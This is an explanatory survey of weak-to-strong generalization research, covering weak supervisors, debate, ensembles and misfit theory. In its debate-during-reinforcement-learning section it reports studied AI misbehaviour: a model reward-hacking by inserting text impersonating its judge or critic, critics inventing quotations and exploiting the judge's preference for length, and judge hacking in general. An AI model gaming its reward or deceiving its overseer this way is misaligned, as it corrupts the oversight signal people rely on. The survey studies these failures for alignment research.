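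In one example, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor left out the doubling and answered 15. The student's most common answer was 25, which is correct, so it learned to prefer its own solution to the supervisor's. None of the method's four steps requires knowing the correct answer, and in that respect it follows the original setup.

With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the model from step 2 scored 56.0% on GSM8K and the final model scored 64.5%. Yang and colleagues present the 56.0% as a 27-point improvement over naive finetuning. But prompting had already reached 56.5%, so most of that improvement only recovered accuracy that naive finetuning had lost. The final model beat prompting by 8 points. Prompting alone reached 64.1% with better examples in the prompt, although it is hard to identify better examples without correct answers.

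The last step makes use of the supervisor's mistakes. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, it raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%. When the researchers built the good and bad examples only from the student's own solutions, accuracy was 62.4%. The supervisor's wrong solutions seem to have taught the student something that its own attempts did not, whereas in OpenAI's experiment the supervisor's errors could only do harm.

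On the hardest MATH problems, the final student also beat the ceiling run. The ceiling is only what one kind of training on correct answers achieves, so a student that learns another way can exceed it. PGR would then be above 1 and would no longer measure how much of the student's ability the supervision had brought out.

Yang and colleagues wanted one experiment to be closer to the future problem of supervising superhuman models, so they used OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems for which they had no solutions to train on. Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b. Without solutions, they could not train the strong model on correct answers to measure its ceiling, and the same would be true of a superhuman model. Of the 313 test questions, the supervisor got 37 right (11.8%), the naive student 39 (12.5%) and the final student 49 (15.7%). The final student got ten more right than the naive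 student, which could easily be luck.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. By mid-2024, Yang and colleagues had found that prompting brought out most of what Llama3-70b could do on GSM8K and MATH, and that finetuning added little or did harm. In 2026 tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 93.8% on GSM8K and 80.5% on MATH with five worked examples in the prompt. The best Llama2-70b student had scored 17% on MATH. When a prompt is enough for a task, training on weak labels can elicit little more, so researchers who want to use this design have to keep finding harder tasks.

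*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) changes what "weak" means. The supervisor is smaller or less accurate but has been trained in long, step-by-step reasoning, while the student has more capacity but lacks that training. The supervisor may therefore be teaching the student a new way of working, not just eliciting what it can already do. In one version of the experiment, the student learns from all of the supervisor's solutions. In the other two, it learns only from those with the right final answer or only from those with the wrong one. Sorting the solutions requires knowing the correct answers, so only the version that uses all the solutions relies purely on weak supervision.

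### Fairness, privacy and preferences

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether fairness, robustness and privacy carry over from supervisor to student along with accuracy. They used Pythia, a family of open models, and kept OpenAI's confidence term in the loss. They compared three strategies: training both models normally, adding a penalty that makes the supervisor more trustworthy, and adding such a penalty for both models.

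The penalty depends on the property. For fairness, it pushes the model to give positive predictions equally often to two groups, such as men and women. For robustness, training includes distorted inputs. For privacy, the researchers limit how much any single training example can change the model, and add noise.

With ordinary training, trustworthiness carried over only to a limited extent. Fairness and robustness improved significantly when both models had the penalty, but privacy showed no sign of carrying over. The improvement is hard to interpret because a student with its own fairness penalty may become fairer regardless of its supervisor. The strategy that applies the penalty only to the supervisor is a cleaner test. None of the three strategies applies it only to the student, a comparison that would have shown how much the supervisor contributes.

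The failure on privacy is less surprising, because this kind of privacy depends on how much a model retains of its own training examples. A supervisor's labels can show the student what a fair decision looks like, but they don't limit what the student retains from a new set of examples.

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied OpenAI's design to the behaviour of AI assistants, using two public datasets on helpful and harmless answers. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters supervised Llama2-70b. The first stage kept OpenAI's design, with the supervisors' answers as weak labels. The supervisors and student then taught each other for three rounds.

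In each round, the student gets one good and one bad answer to every question. The good answer is whichever of the supervisors' answers is least surprising to the student. The bad answer comes from a copy of the student trained to behave badly. The supervisors get their good answers from the student and their bad ones from badly behaved copies of themselves. Lyu and colleagues report that both the student and the supervisors improved, according to automatic measures and human judges, and that having more supervisors helped.

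In OpenAI's experiment the supervisor stays the same throughout, and PGR depends on that. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.75. If the student's answers then help the supervisor reach 70%, PGR drops to 0.5, even though none of the three scores has fallen. The analogy also changes, because people who learned from a superhuman model's answers while supervising it might become better judges or might just come to share its mistakes.

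The use of several supervisors goes back to early 2024. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), by Liu and Alahi, arranges them in levels, each with more specialists than the last and narrower expertise. There are no correct answers to use in matching questions to specialists, so the method uses the student's latest prediction instead. The student then trains on the chosen specialist's labels, and the process repeats. At the end of that year, the overview *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) still listed combining specialised weak supervisors as an open research problem.

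### Correct labels for easy examples

Burns and colleagues also described a version of the problem they called easy-to-hard generalization, in which the supervisor gives reliable labels for easy examples and none for hard ones. Yang and colleagues cite two groups that pursued it in 2024, Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, whose models learn from human annotations on easy tasks to handle difficult ones. Yang and colleagues classify this work as semi-supervised learning because it always needs a small set of trustworthy answers.

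In weak-to-strong training, the student may copy errors in its labels, while in easy-to-hard training the labels are all correct but the student may learn a method that fails on hard problems. A real supervisor of superhuman AI would probably face both problems. People can often recognise an easy question and answer it reliably, so treating all their labels as equally doubtful would discard useful information. But they would also be confidently wrong about some hard questions, and an experiment with only correct labels can't measure the effect of those errors.

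### Weak models' mistakes as prompts

A more recent line of work leaves the strong model untrained and uses weaker models only while it answers. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected the mistakes that three small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, made on about 15,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4o-mini sorted the mistakes into types and wrote a short critique of each. When the strong model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, gets a new problem, its prompt includes up to five of these mistakes with their critiques. In the better of two versions, the examples cover the small models' most common types of mistake.

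This works only if small and large models fail in similar ways. Wu and colleagues ranked types of mistakes by frequency and compared the small Qwen models, taken together, with the large one. The rank correlation was 0.91, and nine of the ten most common types were the same. Between small Llama models and the large Qwen model, the correlation was 0.46, and only four of the ten matched. This matters for OpenAI's main experiments, in which supervisor and student came from the same family. If a student already tends to make the same kinds of mistakes as its supervisor, the supervisor's labels will do less to correct them.

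To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers replaced parts of the method one at a time. These are the large Qwen model's results on MATH:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five fixed correct solutions | 80.5% |
| Small models' wrong answers without critiques | 81.0% |
| Correct solutions retrieved in the same way | 81.1% |
| Critiques not matched to types of mistake | 81.4% |
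| Critiques with the types shuffled | 81.6% |
| Full method | 84.0% |

The small models' wrong answers add half a point on their own. Most of the gain depends on critiques that fit the mistakes the large model is likely to make, and a model outside the Qwen family writes those critiques. Finding the small models' mistakes also requires correct answers. The small models mainly contribute information about which mistakes are common.

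Among the main comparisons, the strongest alternative on MATH was to have the model answer five times and take the most common answer, which scored 83.2%. The full method does better on MATH by a statistically significant margin, but on the other four tests, including the hardest competition problems, the differences could be due to chance. Its main benefit is that it uses fewer tokens (word fragments), about 3,900 per problem instead of about 5,100. Wu and colleagues also compare their method with W2S-AlignTree, another 2026 method in which a weak model guides the strong one while it answers. W2S-AlignTree scored 83.5% on MATH and also needed five attempts per problem.

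Wu and colleagues describe their method as inference-time weak-to-strong generalization. It uses no weak labels, trains no student and includes no comparison with a strong model trained on ground-truth labels, so it keeps only the original design's flow of information from weak to strong.

### A weaker model with the correct answers

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "weak-to-strong generalization" to a setup even further from OpenAI's. Its method, Critique-GRPO, builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from. Critique-GRPO then supplies a critique, has the model correct its answers, and adds some of the corrected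 answers to the training.

In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model corrects the student's answers, which the student normally corrects itself. The student is Qwen3-8B, and the weaker model is Qwen3-8B-Base, which is the same size but lacks the student's later training. The weaker model receives a critique that marks an answer as wrong and includes the correct one. Correct answers also determine the student's rewards and partly determine which corrections it trains on.

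The student averaged 65.6% over eight tests, up from 53.2% before training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a weaker model's corrections can significantly improve a stronger model. But ordinary GRPO, with no weaker model, reached 63.8%, so it accounts for more than ten of the twelve points. When the student corrected its own answers after the same kind of critique, it averaged 66.3%, slightly more than with the weaker model's help. The experiment shows that a weaker model can correct the student's answers almost as well as the student can, provided it is given the correct answers. A supervisor that has those answers isn't weak in OpenAI's sense, even if it is a small model.

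### How much of the design survived

The table compares ten lines of follow-up work, including EleutherAI's replication:

| Work | Source of supervision | Correct answers in the student's training | How the researchers judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | One weaker model | None | Ceiling run and PGR |
| Guo and colleagues | One weaker model | In most experiments | Accuracy, with a ceiling run |
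| *Co-Supervised Learning* | Several specialised weaker models | None | Accuracy in visual recognition |
| Yang and colleagues | One weaker model and the student's own answers | None | Accuracy, with a ceiling run where solutions exist |
| Lyu and colleagues | Several weaker models that also learn from the student | None | Automatic measures and human judges |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | One weaker model, with added penalties | None | Fairness, robustness and privacy |
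| *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* | One weaker model trained to reason | Used to sort solutions in two of three versions | Comparison of the three versions |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | People who label easy examples | Yes, for easy examples | Results on hard examples |
| Wu and colleagues | Weaker models' mistakes, with another model's critiques | No training, but used to find the mistakes | Accuracy against other prompts |
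| Zhang and colleagues | A weaker model's corrections | Yes, in rewards and critiques | Accuracy against ordinary GRPO |

The comparison with superhuman AI is common in the earlier papers and rarer in the later ones. Guo et al., Yang et al. and Lyu et al. all begin with the problem of supervising models that surpass people. Pawelczyk et al. cite the use of AI in healthcare, finance and law as their motivation, and the two 2026 methods are meant to make models reason better or more efficiently. Those aims remove the reason for withholding correct answers, because somebody who wants a better mathematics model today and has an answer key will use it.

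PGR requires a ceiling run and a fixed supervisor, so it doesn't fit methods that dropped either one. It is still useful to researchers who study weak supervision for its own sake, and in 2026 Anthropic chose it as the score AI agents would try to raise.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far the subject has spread. Its review of the field cites about 30 later papers, nearly half of them theoretical. Five combine several weak supervisors, and only four are listed under new tasks and scenarios, namely the papers on vision, reasoning and trustworthiness discussed above and one other. The paper is itself largely theoretical, so its selection probably favours theory. Lang and colleagues built their comparison of losses on OpenAI's released code.

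Citation counts would be a poor measure of the OpenAI paper's influence. EleutherAI's full replication would count the same as *CritICL*, which cites the original as background for a method that involves no training. Citation counts also don't distinguish papers that confirm OpenAI's results from papers that report a failure, as Yang and colleagues do for naive finetuning.

The review also applies OpenAI's design to hundreds of saved versions of Pythia and OLMo models, taken at different points in pretraining, to measure when the ability to learn from a weaker supervisor develops. OpenAI had tested only finished models. Students from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors, and the effect appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

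## Does debate help a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

Debate can make a weak supervisor's labels more accurate, at least when the supervisor can check what the debaters claim. It's less certain that a student trained on those labels also improves. Two small experiments in 2024 and 2025 reached opposite conclusions. The best evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study of August 2026, in which debate raised a model's peak accuracy on mathematics problems by about two percentage points and kept it from falling as training continued.

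Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that help a supervisor judge work it could not judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a false claim gives the opponent something to expose.

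Weak-to-strong training uses the supervisor's labels as they are and is meant to get the student to generalize beyond them, whereas debate is meant to improve the labels. The two can therefore be used in sequence. The strong model argues, the weak model uses the arguments to label examples, and the strong model then trains on those labels. In 2023, Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, wrote about combining the two approaches.

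An experiment on debate can measure the accuracy of the judge's labels after a debate, or the accuracy of the student trained on them. A more accurate judge may not produce a more accurate student. If the student already avoided copying many of the judge's mistakes, it gains little when debate removes them. Persuasive debaters could also leave the judge with fewer but more systematic errors, and OpenAI's tests with artificial supervisors suggest that students quickly learn to copy systematic errors.

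### A debate that made the judge worse

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, measured both accuracies on the SciQ science questions. Their judge was Qwen-1.8B-chat, a small assistant model that had not been trained on the task. Two copies of Qwen-7B, a base model, debated whether a proposed answer was correct, and Qwen-7B later served as the student.

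The debate ran for three rounds. In the first, each debater explained its reasons without seeing the other's explanation. In the next two, each revised its explanation after reading its opponent's. The judge saw only the latest pair of explanations and answered yes or no, and these answers became the weak labels.

The researchers also tried a simpler kind of help, in which Qwen-7B wrote some background knowledge about the question without taking a side.

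| Help for the judge | Judge's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Both the judge and the student were slightly less accurate with debate than with no help. The student's drop of 0.4 points could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. In one failure, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. The judge rejected this answer when it saw only the question, but accepted it after reading a debater's argument that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms.

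Sang and colleagues suspect that the debates were too long for such a small judge and that the base models followed the debate instructions poorly. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite answers. That last explanation looks wrong, because in 2026 debate helped on programming, logic and mathematics problems, which have definite answers.

Background knowledge raised the judge's accuracy by 7.3 points but the student's by only 2.2. When the judge had no help, the student was already 15 points more accurate than the judge, so the student was probably not copying most of the mistakes that the background knowledge removed.

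The strong model can also assist without arguing. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, 2025), it writes a small decision tree for each example, and the weak model picks out the informative parts before choosing a label. The paper reports good results on six preference datasets.

### Ensembles of weak supervisors

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so mistakes made by only one tend to cancel out. Sang and colleagues tested ensembles on SciQ with GPT-2 models. For one ensemble, they used bagging, which meant training copies of the supervisor on different random samples of the data. For another, they trained classifiers on 13 internal layers of GPT-2 Medium.

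| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2 Large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 Small | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 GPT-2 Small, bagged | 68.9% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 Medium | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven GPT-2 Medium, bagged | 71.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of GPT-2 Medium | 71.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Bagging raised the small supervisor's accuracy by 2.8 points but did not improve the largest student, which ended up less accurate than its supervisor. The researchers think the gap between the two models was too wide for the improvement to transfer. Among the GPT-2 Medium ensembles, the more accurate supervisor produced the less accurate students. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety that bagging preserved among the combined models.

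These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In another set of experiments in the paper, GPT-2 Small scored 68.5% without ensembling, compared with 66.1% here, a difference nearly as large as the whole gain from bagging. The results still show that a better supervisor doesn't guarantee a better student, but they are too noisy to establish why.

Those separate experiments tested boosting, which trains models one after another, with each new model concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The better of two versions raised the supervisor's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5%, but the GPT-2 XL student's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.9%. In the other version, the third model's accuracy was already close to that of guessing. EnsemW2S, a method from Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), also combines weak models step by step to correct earlier shortcomings, but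 it does so for each token as the models generate text.

### Giving the weak model the debate transcript

Lang, Huang and Li, who also developed the selective method for choosing labels, reached a more favourable result than Sang and colleagues in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). In their experiments, two copies of Qwen-14B debated and Qwen-7B was the weak model.

1. The debaters receive opposite answers at random. One argues for its answer, the other argues against it and lists flaws in the argument, and the first replies.
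2. The researchers append the transcript to the question and finetune Qwen-7B on these longer inputs with correct labels.
3. They do this four times, with a different debate transcript for each copy of the weak model, and average the four predictions to get a weak label.
4. They train Qwen-14B on the weak labels.

The weak model therefore learns from correct answers how to use a debate, whereas the judge in Sang and colleagues' experiment had no such training. The weak model is also larger than that judge. Either difference could explain why debate stopped being harmful.

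The researchers compared the full method with naive finetuning, with OpenAI's confidence loss and with simpler versions of their own method. The table gives accuracies and PGR in percent:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of unaided weak model | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Accuracy of ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |
| PGR, naive finetuning | 44.1 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
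| PGR, confidence loss | 41.2 | 56.4 | 17.4 | 35.0 |
| PGR, debate with one weak model | 50.0 | 56.4 | 39.1 | 35.0 |
| PGR, one debate with four weak models | 52.9 | 59.0 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| PGR, four debates with four weak models | 76.5 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 70.0 |

The full method beat naive finetuning by 18 to 35 points of PGR and the confidence loss by 13 to 39. But it was only 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than naive finetuning, because the weak model was at most 3.9 points below the ceiling. The tables have no error bars, but on a test of 2,000 questions, one standard error at 92% accuracy is about 0.6 points.

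The AnthropicHH column should be disregarded because the ceiling model scored only 50.8%. The dataset records which of two assistant answers people preferred, and the researchers balanced it so that guessing scores 50%. Even training on correct labels therefore taught the model almost nothing, and a PGR of 70% there means recovering most of a gap between scores close to chance.

On the other three datasets, debate with a single weak model raised the student's accuracy by only 0.2 points over naive finetuning. Most of the improvement came from averaging four models that had read different debates. Lang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble works because the arguments vary, which fits their comparison with four models that shared one debate. But they didn't test an ensemble without debate, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires debate.

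They also don't report the accuracy of the weak models that read the debates. They measure PGR from the accuracy of the unaided weak model, so it combines any improvement in the labels with any generalization beyond them. If the four weak models together had scored 92.0% on SciQ, for example, the student's score of 92.6% would have recovered 0.6 of the 1.4 points remaining to the strong ceiling, or 43%. That is about the same as under naive finetuning, so debate would have helped only by improving the labels.

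The paper also compares debate with consultancy, in which a single copy of the strong model argues for a randomly chosen answer. Debate did better on all four datasets, but the researchers note that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Longer debates didn't help, and accuracy fell after three turns.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, also propose combining debate with weak-to-strong training, but their paper adds no dependable evidence. Its experimental setup repeats OpenAI's, including the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in compute, the 22 language tasks and the settings of the confidence loss. They write that they used these models through OpenAI's API and replaced the final layer of each, but OpenAI has not released that series of models, and its public API does not let users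 replace layers. Without an explanation of how they got this access, their figures can't count as an independent test. The paper also describes the tasks as covering ethics, as OpenAI's did, but none of the 22 datasets it lists is about ethics. Finally, the formula for training the strong model minimises the score that the judge gives to the model's explanation, so as written it would reward bad explanations.

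### When debate helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied only the judge, with much more capable models. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also read arguments from the proposer alone, which the researchers call open consultancy. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant assigned a random answer, because the proposer defends its own answer.

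The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, rather than summarizing what it had read.

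| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

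Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, but the changes for the last two could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. That would matter in training, because approving wrong solutions trains the student to produce more of them.

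Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of accepting them. In the two pairs that gained nothing from debate, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it could read the critic's opinion. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, which is a common argument for why debate should work, but this advantage didn't predict where debate helped.

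Five pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. Each pair met both requirements or neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, offers a simpler explanation, that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. The code results fit this too, since the only judge that benefited there could solve 65% of the problems by itself, compared with 59% and 52% for the other two.

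Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. A single critique seems to be enough for labelling examples, and it takes less compute.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 also ended up within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have produced similar labels. A judge is useful when the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment didn't test that case because the critics could argue for whichever side they believed. The similarity also raises a doubt about combining debate with weak-to-strong training, because if the labels mostly repeat the strong model's own opinion, a student of the same strength may learn little from them.

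Results with other judges are mixed. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which tested models on questions about images, found that judges were consistently more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But when one debater was much more accurate than the other, results got worse under both methods. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference its title describes. The three successful pairs above show that some weaker models do benefit. But if the difference is common, experiments with small models will underestimate how much debate could help people.

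### Debate during reinforcement learning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues made debate part of the strong model's training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model supplies the reward, and the model in training tends to find and exploit the judge's systematic errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles the overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes that OpenAI found in 2023, except that the model can now search for answers that trigger those mistakes.

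The strong model was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The strong model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticized her solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training improved both roles at once. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train a separate comparison model as the ceiling.

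Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her answers, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

The strong model's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% when trained without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when trained on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues call this PGR, but OpenAI measures PGR from the supervisor's accuracy. Measured that way, from the 66.7% of problems the judge model solved by itself, PGR is 0.56 without debate and 0.76 with it. The strong model thus outperformed its supervisor even without debate, and debate increased the margin.

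Comparing peak accuracy probably understates the benefit of debate, because finding the peak requires correct answers. Someone without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and would lose accuracy by continuing past the peak without debate. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem when they used correct labels to decide when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking then set in faster. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with Bob alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply had shown no advantage. This agrees with the results of Elasky and colleagues, whose successful judges could already check most claims themselves. Rebuttals may mainly help judges that can't check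 most claims on their own.

The extra round did not make the arguments more honest. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. Debate still improved the final answers, but on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, researchers would find it harder to notice if such tactics began to win.

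Bob's critiques also needed a limit of 50 to 150 words. Without one, they grew longer and longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training will end in judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which the student also became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A key difference, they say, is that the model in that study could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting the length of its reasoning.

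In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob correct answers to learn from. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Debate may therefore be limited more by the judge's ability to recognise a good argument than by the strong model's ability to find mistakes.

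## Why can a student outperform the teacher that labelled its data?

A student can outperform its teacher, as mathematical papers usually call the weak supervisor, when the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the correct answers. Theories published since 2024 differ mainly over what makes the mistakes harder to learn. The cause could be how the student represents the data, its tendency to treat similar examples alike, or the fact that some of the teacher's error is noise. Two papers from May 2026 add an account of what pretraining contributes. All of these theories rely on simplified models of training, and the tests on real models have been small.

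### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

Each term is an average squared difference. The student's and teacher's errors measure how far their predictions are from the correct answers, and the misfit measures how far the trained student's predictions are from the weak labels. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

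The inequality is attractive because measuring the misfit takes no correct answers. In principle, people who couldn't check a single answer could still put a lower limit on how much the student had improved. But it depends on four assumptions:

1. The task is to predict a number, and training minimises the squared difference from the weak labels.
2. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This is true if finetuning changes only a final linear layer.
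3. The student can represent the correct function exactly. Theorists call this realizability.
4. Training finds the best possible fit, as it would with unlimited data.

The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, which can be wrong in any way at all.

The short proof uses t for the correct function, w for the teacher's function, s for the student's function after training, and E[…] for the average over all examples.

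1. Training picks the function in the student's set that is closest to w, and that function is s.
2. The set is convex and contains both s and t, so it also contains s + λ(t − s) for any λ between 0 and 1. This is the student moved a fraction λ of the way towards the correct function.
3. The moved student can't be closer to w than s is. Its squared distance from w is E[(w − s)²] − 2λE[(w − s)(t − s)] + λ²E[(t − s)²], so the last two terms can't add up to less than zero.
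4. Dividing those two terms by λ and letting λ shrink to zero leaves E[(w − s)(t − s)] ≤ 0.
5. The teacher's error, E[(w − t)²], equals E[(w − s)²] + E[(t − s)²] − 2E[(w − s)(t − s)]. The first term is the misfit, the second is the student's error and, by step 4, the third only adds to the total. The teacher's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

Geometrically, s is the projection of w onto the student's set. The three functions form a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality extends Pythagoras's theorem to such triangles. If the student can learn every linear function of its representation, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

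Suppose two questions are paraphrases of each other, the correct answer to both is 1, and the student always gives paraphrases the same answer. The teacher answers 0.4 to one and 1.2 to the other, so its average squared error is 0.20. The student fits these labels best by answering 0.8 to both, which gives it an error of 0.04. This is lower than the teacher's error by 0.16, which is exactly the student's misfit, the average squared difference between its answers and the teacher's.

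The student removed the inconsistency between the teacher's two answers but kept the teacher's tendency to answer too low. If the teacher had answered 0.8 both times, the student would have copied it exactly, with no misfit and no gain. A student flexible enough to fit any labels would also gain nothing. On this account, a strong student outperforms its teacher because it can't reproduce some of the teacher's errors, provided it can still express the correct answer.

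Charikar and colleagues also relaxed the third and fourth assumptions. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, the bound gets an extra term proportional to the square root of ε. This term can be large even when ε is small. An ε of 0.01, for example, has a square root of 0.1, nearly as large as the misfit of 0.12 in the first example. Further terms account for the limited number of weak labels and shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

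### Does the gain match the misfit in practice?

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and the misfit were almost equal in simulations with small neural networks, even when they added a nonlinear step that broke the convexity assumption. They then trained models to predict physical properties of real molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a language-model-like network pretrained on chemical structures, and the teachers were eight much smaller networks of the same kind. The researchers report that the misfit again described the gain accurately. The results largely followed the same trend when BERT models scored essays by English learners and French-language models rated reviews of public services.

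The published results for the molecules don't always satisfy the simple bound, which says that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. On Lipop, all eight students exceeded the bound, and even the best had an error of 1.07 against a bound of 0.90. On ESOL, the bound was negative for four of the eight teachers, and a squared error can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms can't be ignored there. The misfit tracks the student's gain over its teacher on these tasks, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum gain.

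They also proposed a practical rule for anyone with several weak teachers, which is to train one student on each teacher's labels and pick the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. The rule picked the best of the eight students on Lipop and ESOL but not on FreeSolv. Choosing the student of the largest teacher would have given the same result on the first two datasets and a slightly lower error on FreeSolv (4.78 against 5.00, well within the noise). These tests therefore don't show that using the misfit improves the choice.

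In another simulation, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network with the better representation taught the one with the worse. The misfit then matched how much accuracy the student lost relative to its teacher. A larger network can also be the one with the worse representation. An eight-layer network pretrained on much less data than a two-layer one learned a worse representation, and it was less accurate than the two-layer network after training on that network's labels. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student is much better than its teacher or much worse. To tell which, people need to know whether the student can represent the correct answers, and they can't easily check that without having those answers.

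### Misfit for classification

OpenAI's tasks were mostly yes-or-no questions, which models don't learn with squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to a family of error measures called Bregman divergences. The family includes squared error and KL divergence. A version of Pythagoras's theorem holds for all of these measures, even those that depend on the order of the two things compared. For classification it gives

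student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student ‖ weak label)

The cross-entropies compare the predictions with the correct answers, and the last term is the new misfit. The proof works only if training minimises the divergence with the student's prediction as the first argument, which is the reverse KL loss. Naive finetuning has the student's prediction as the second argument, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

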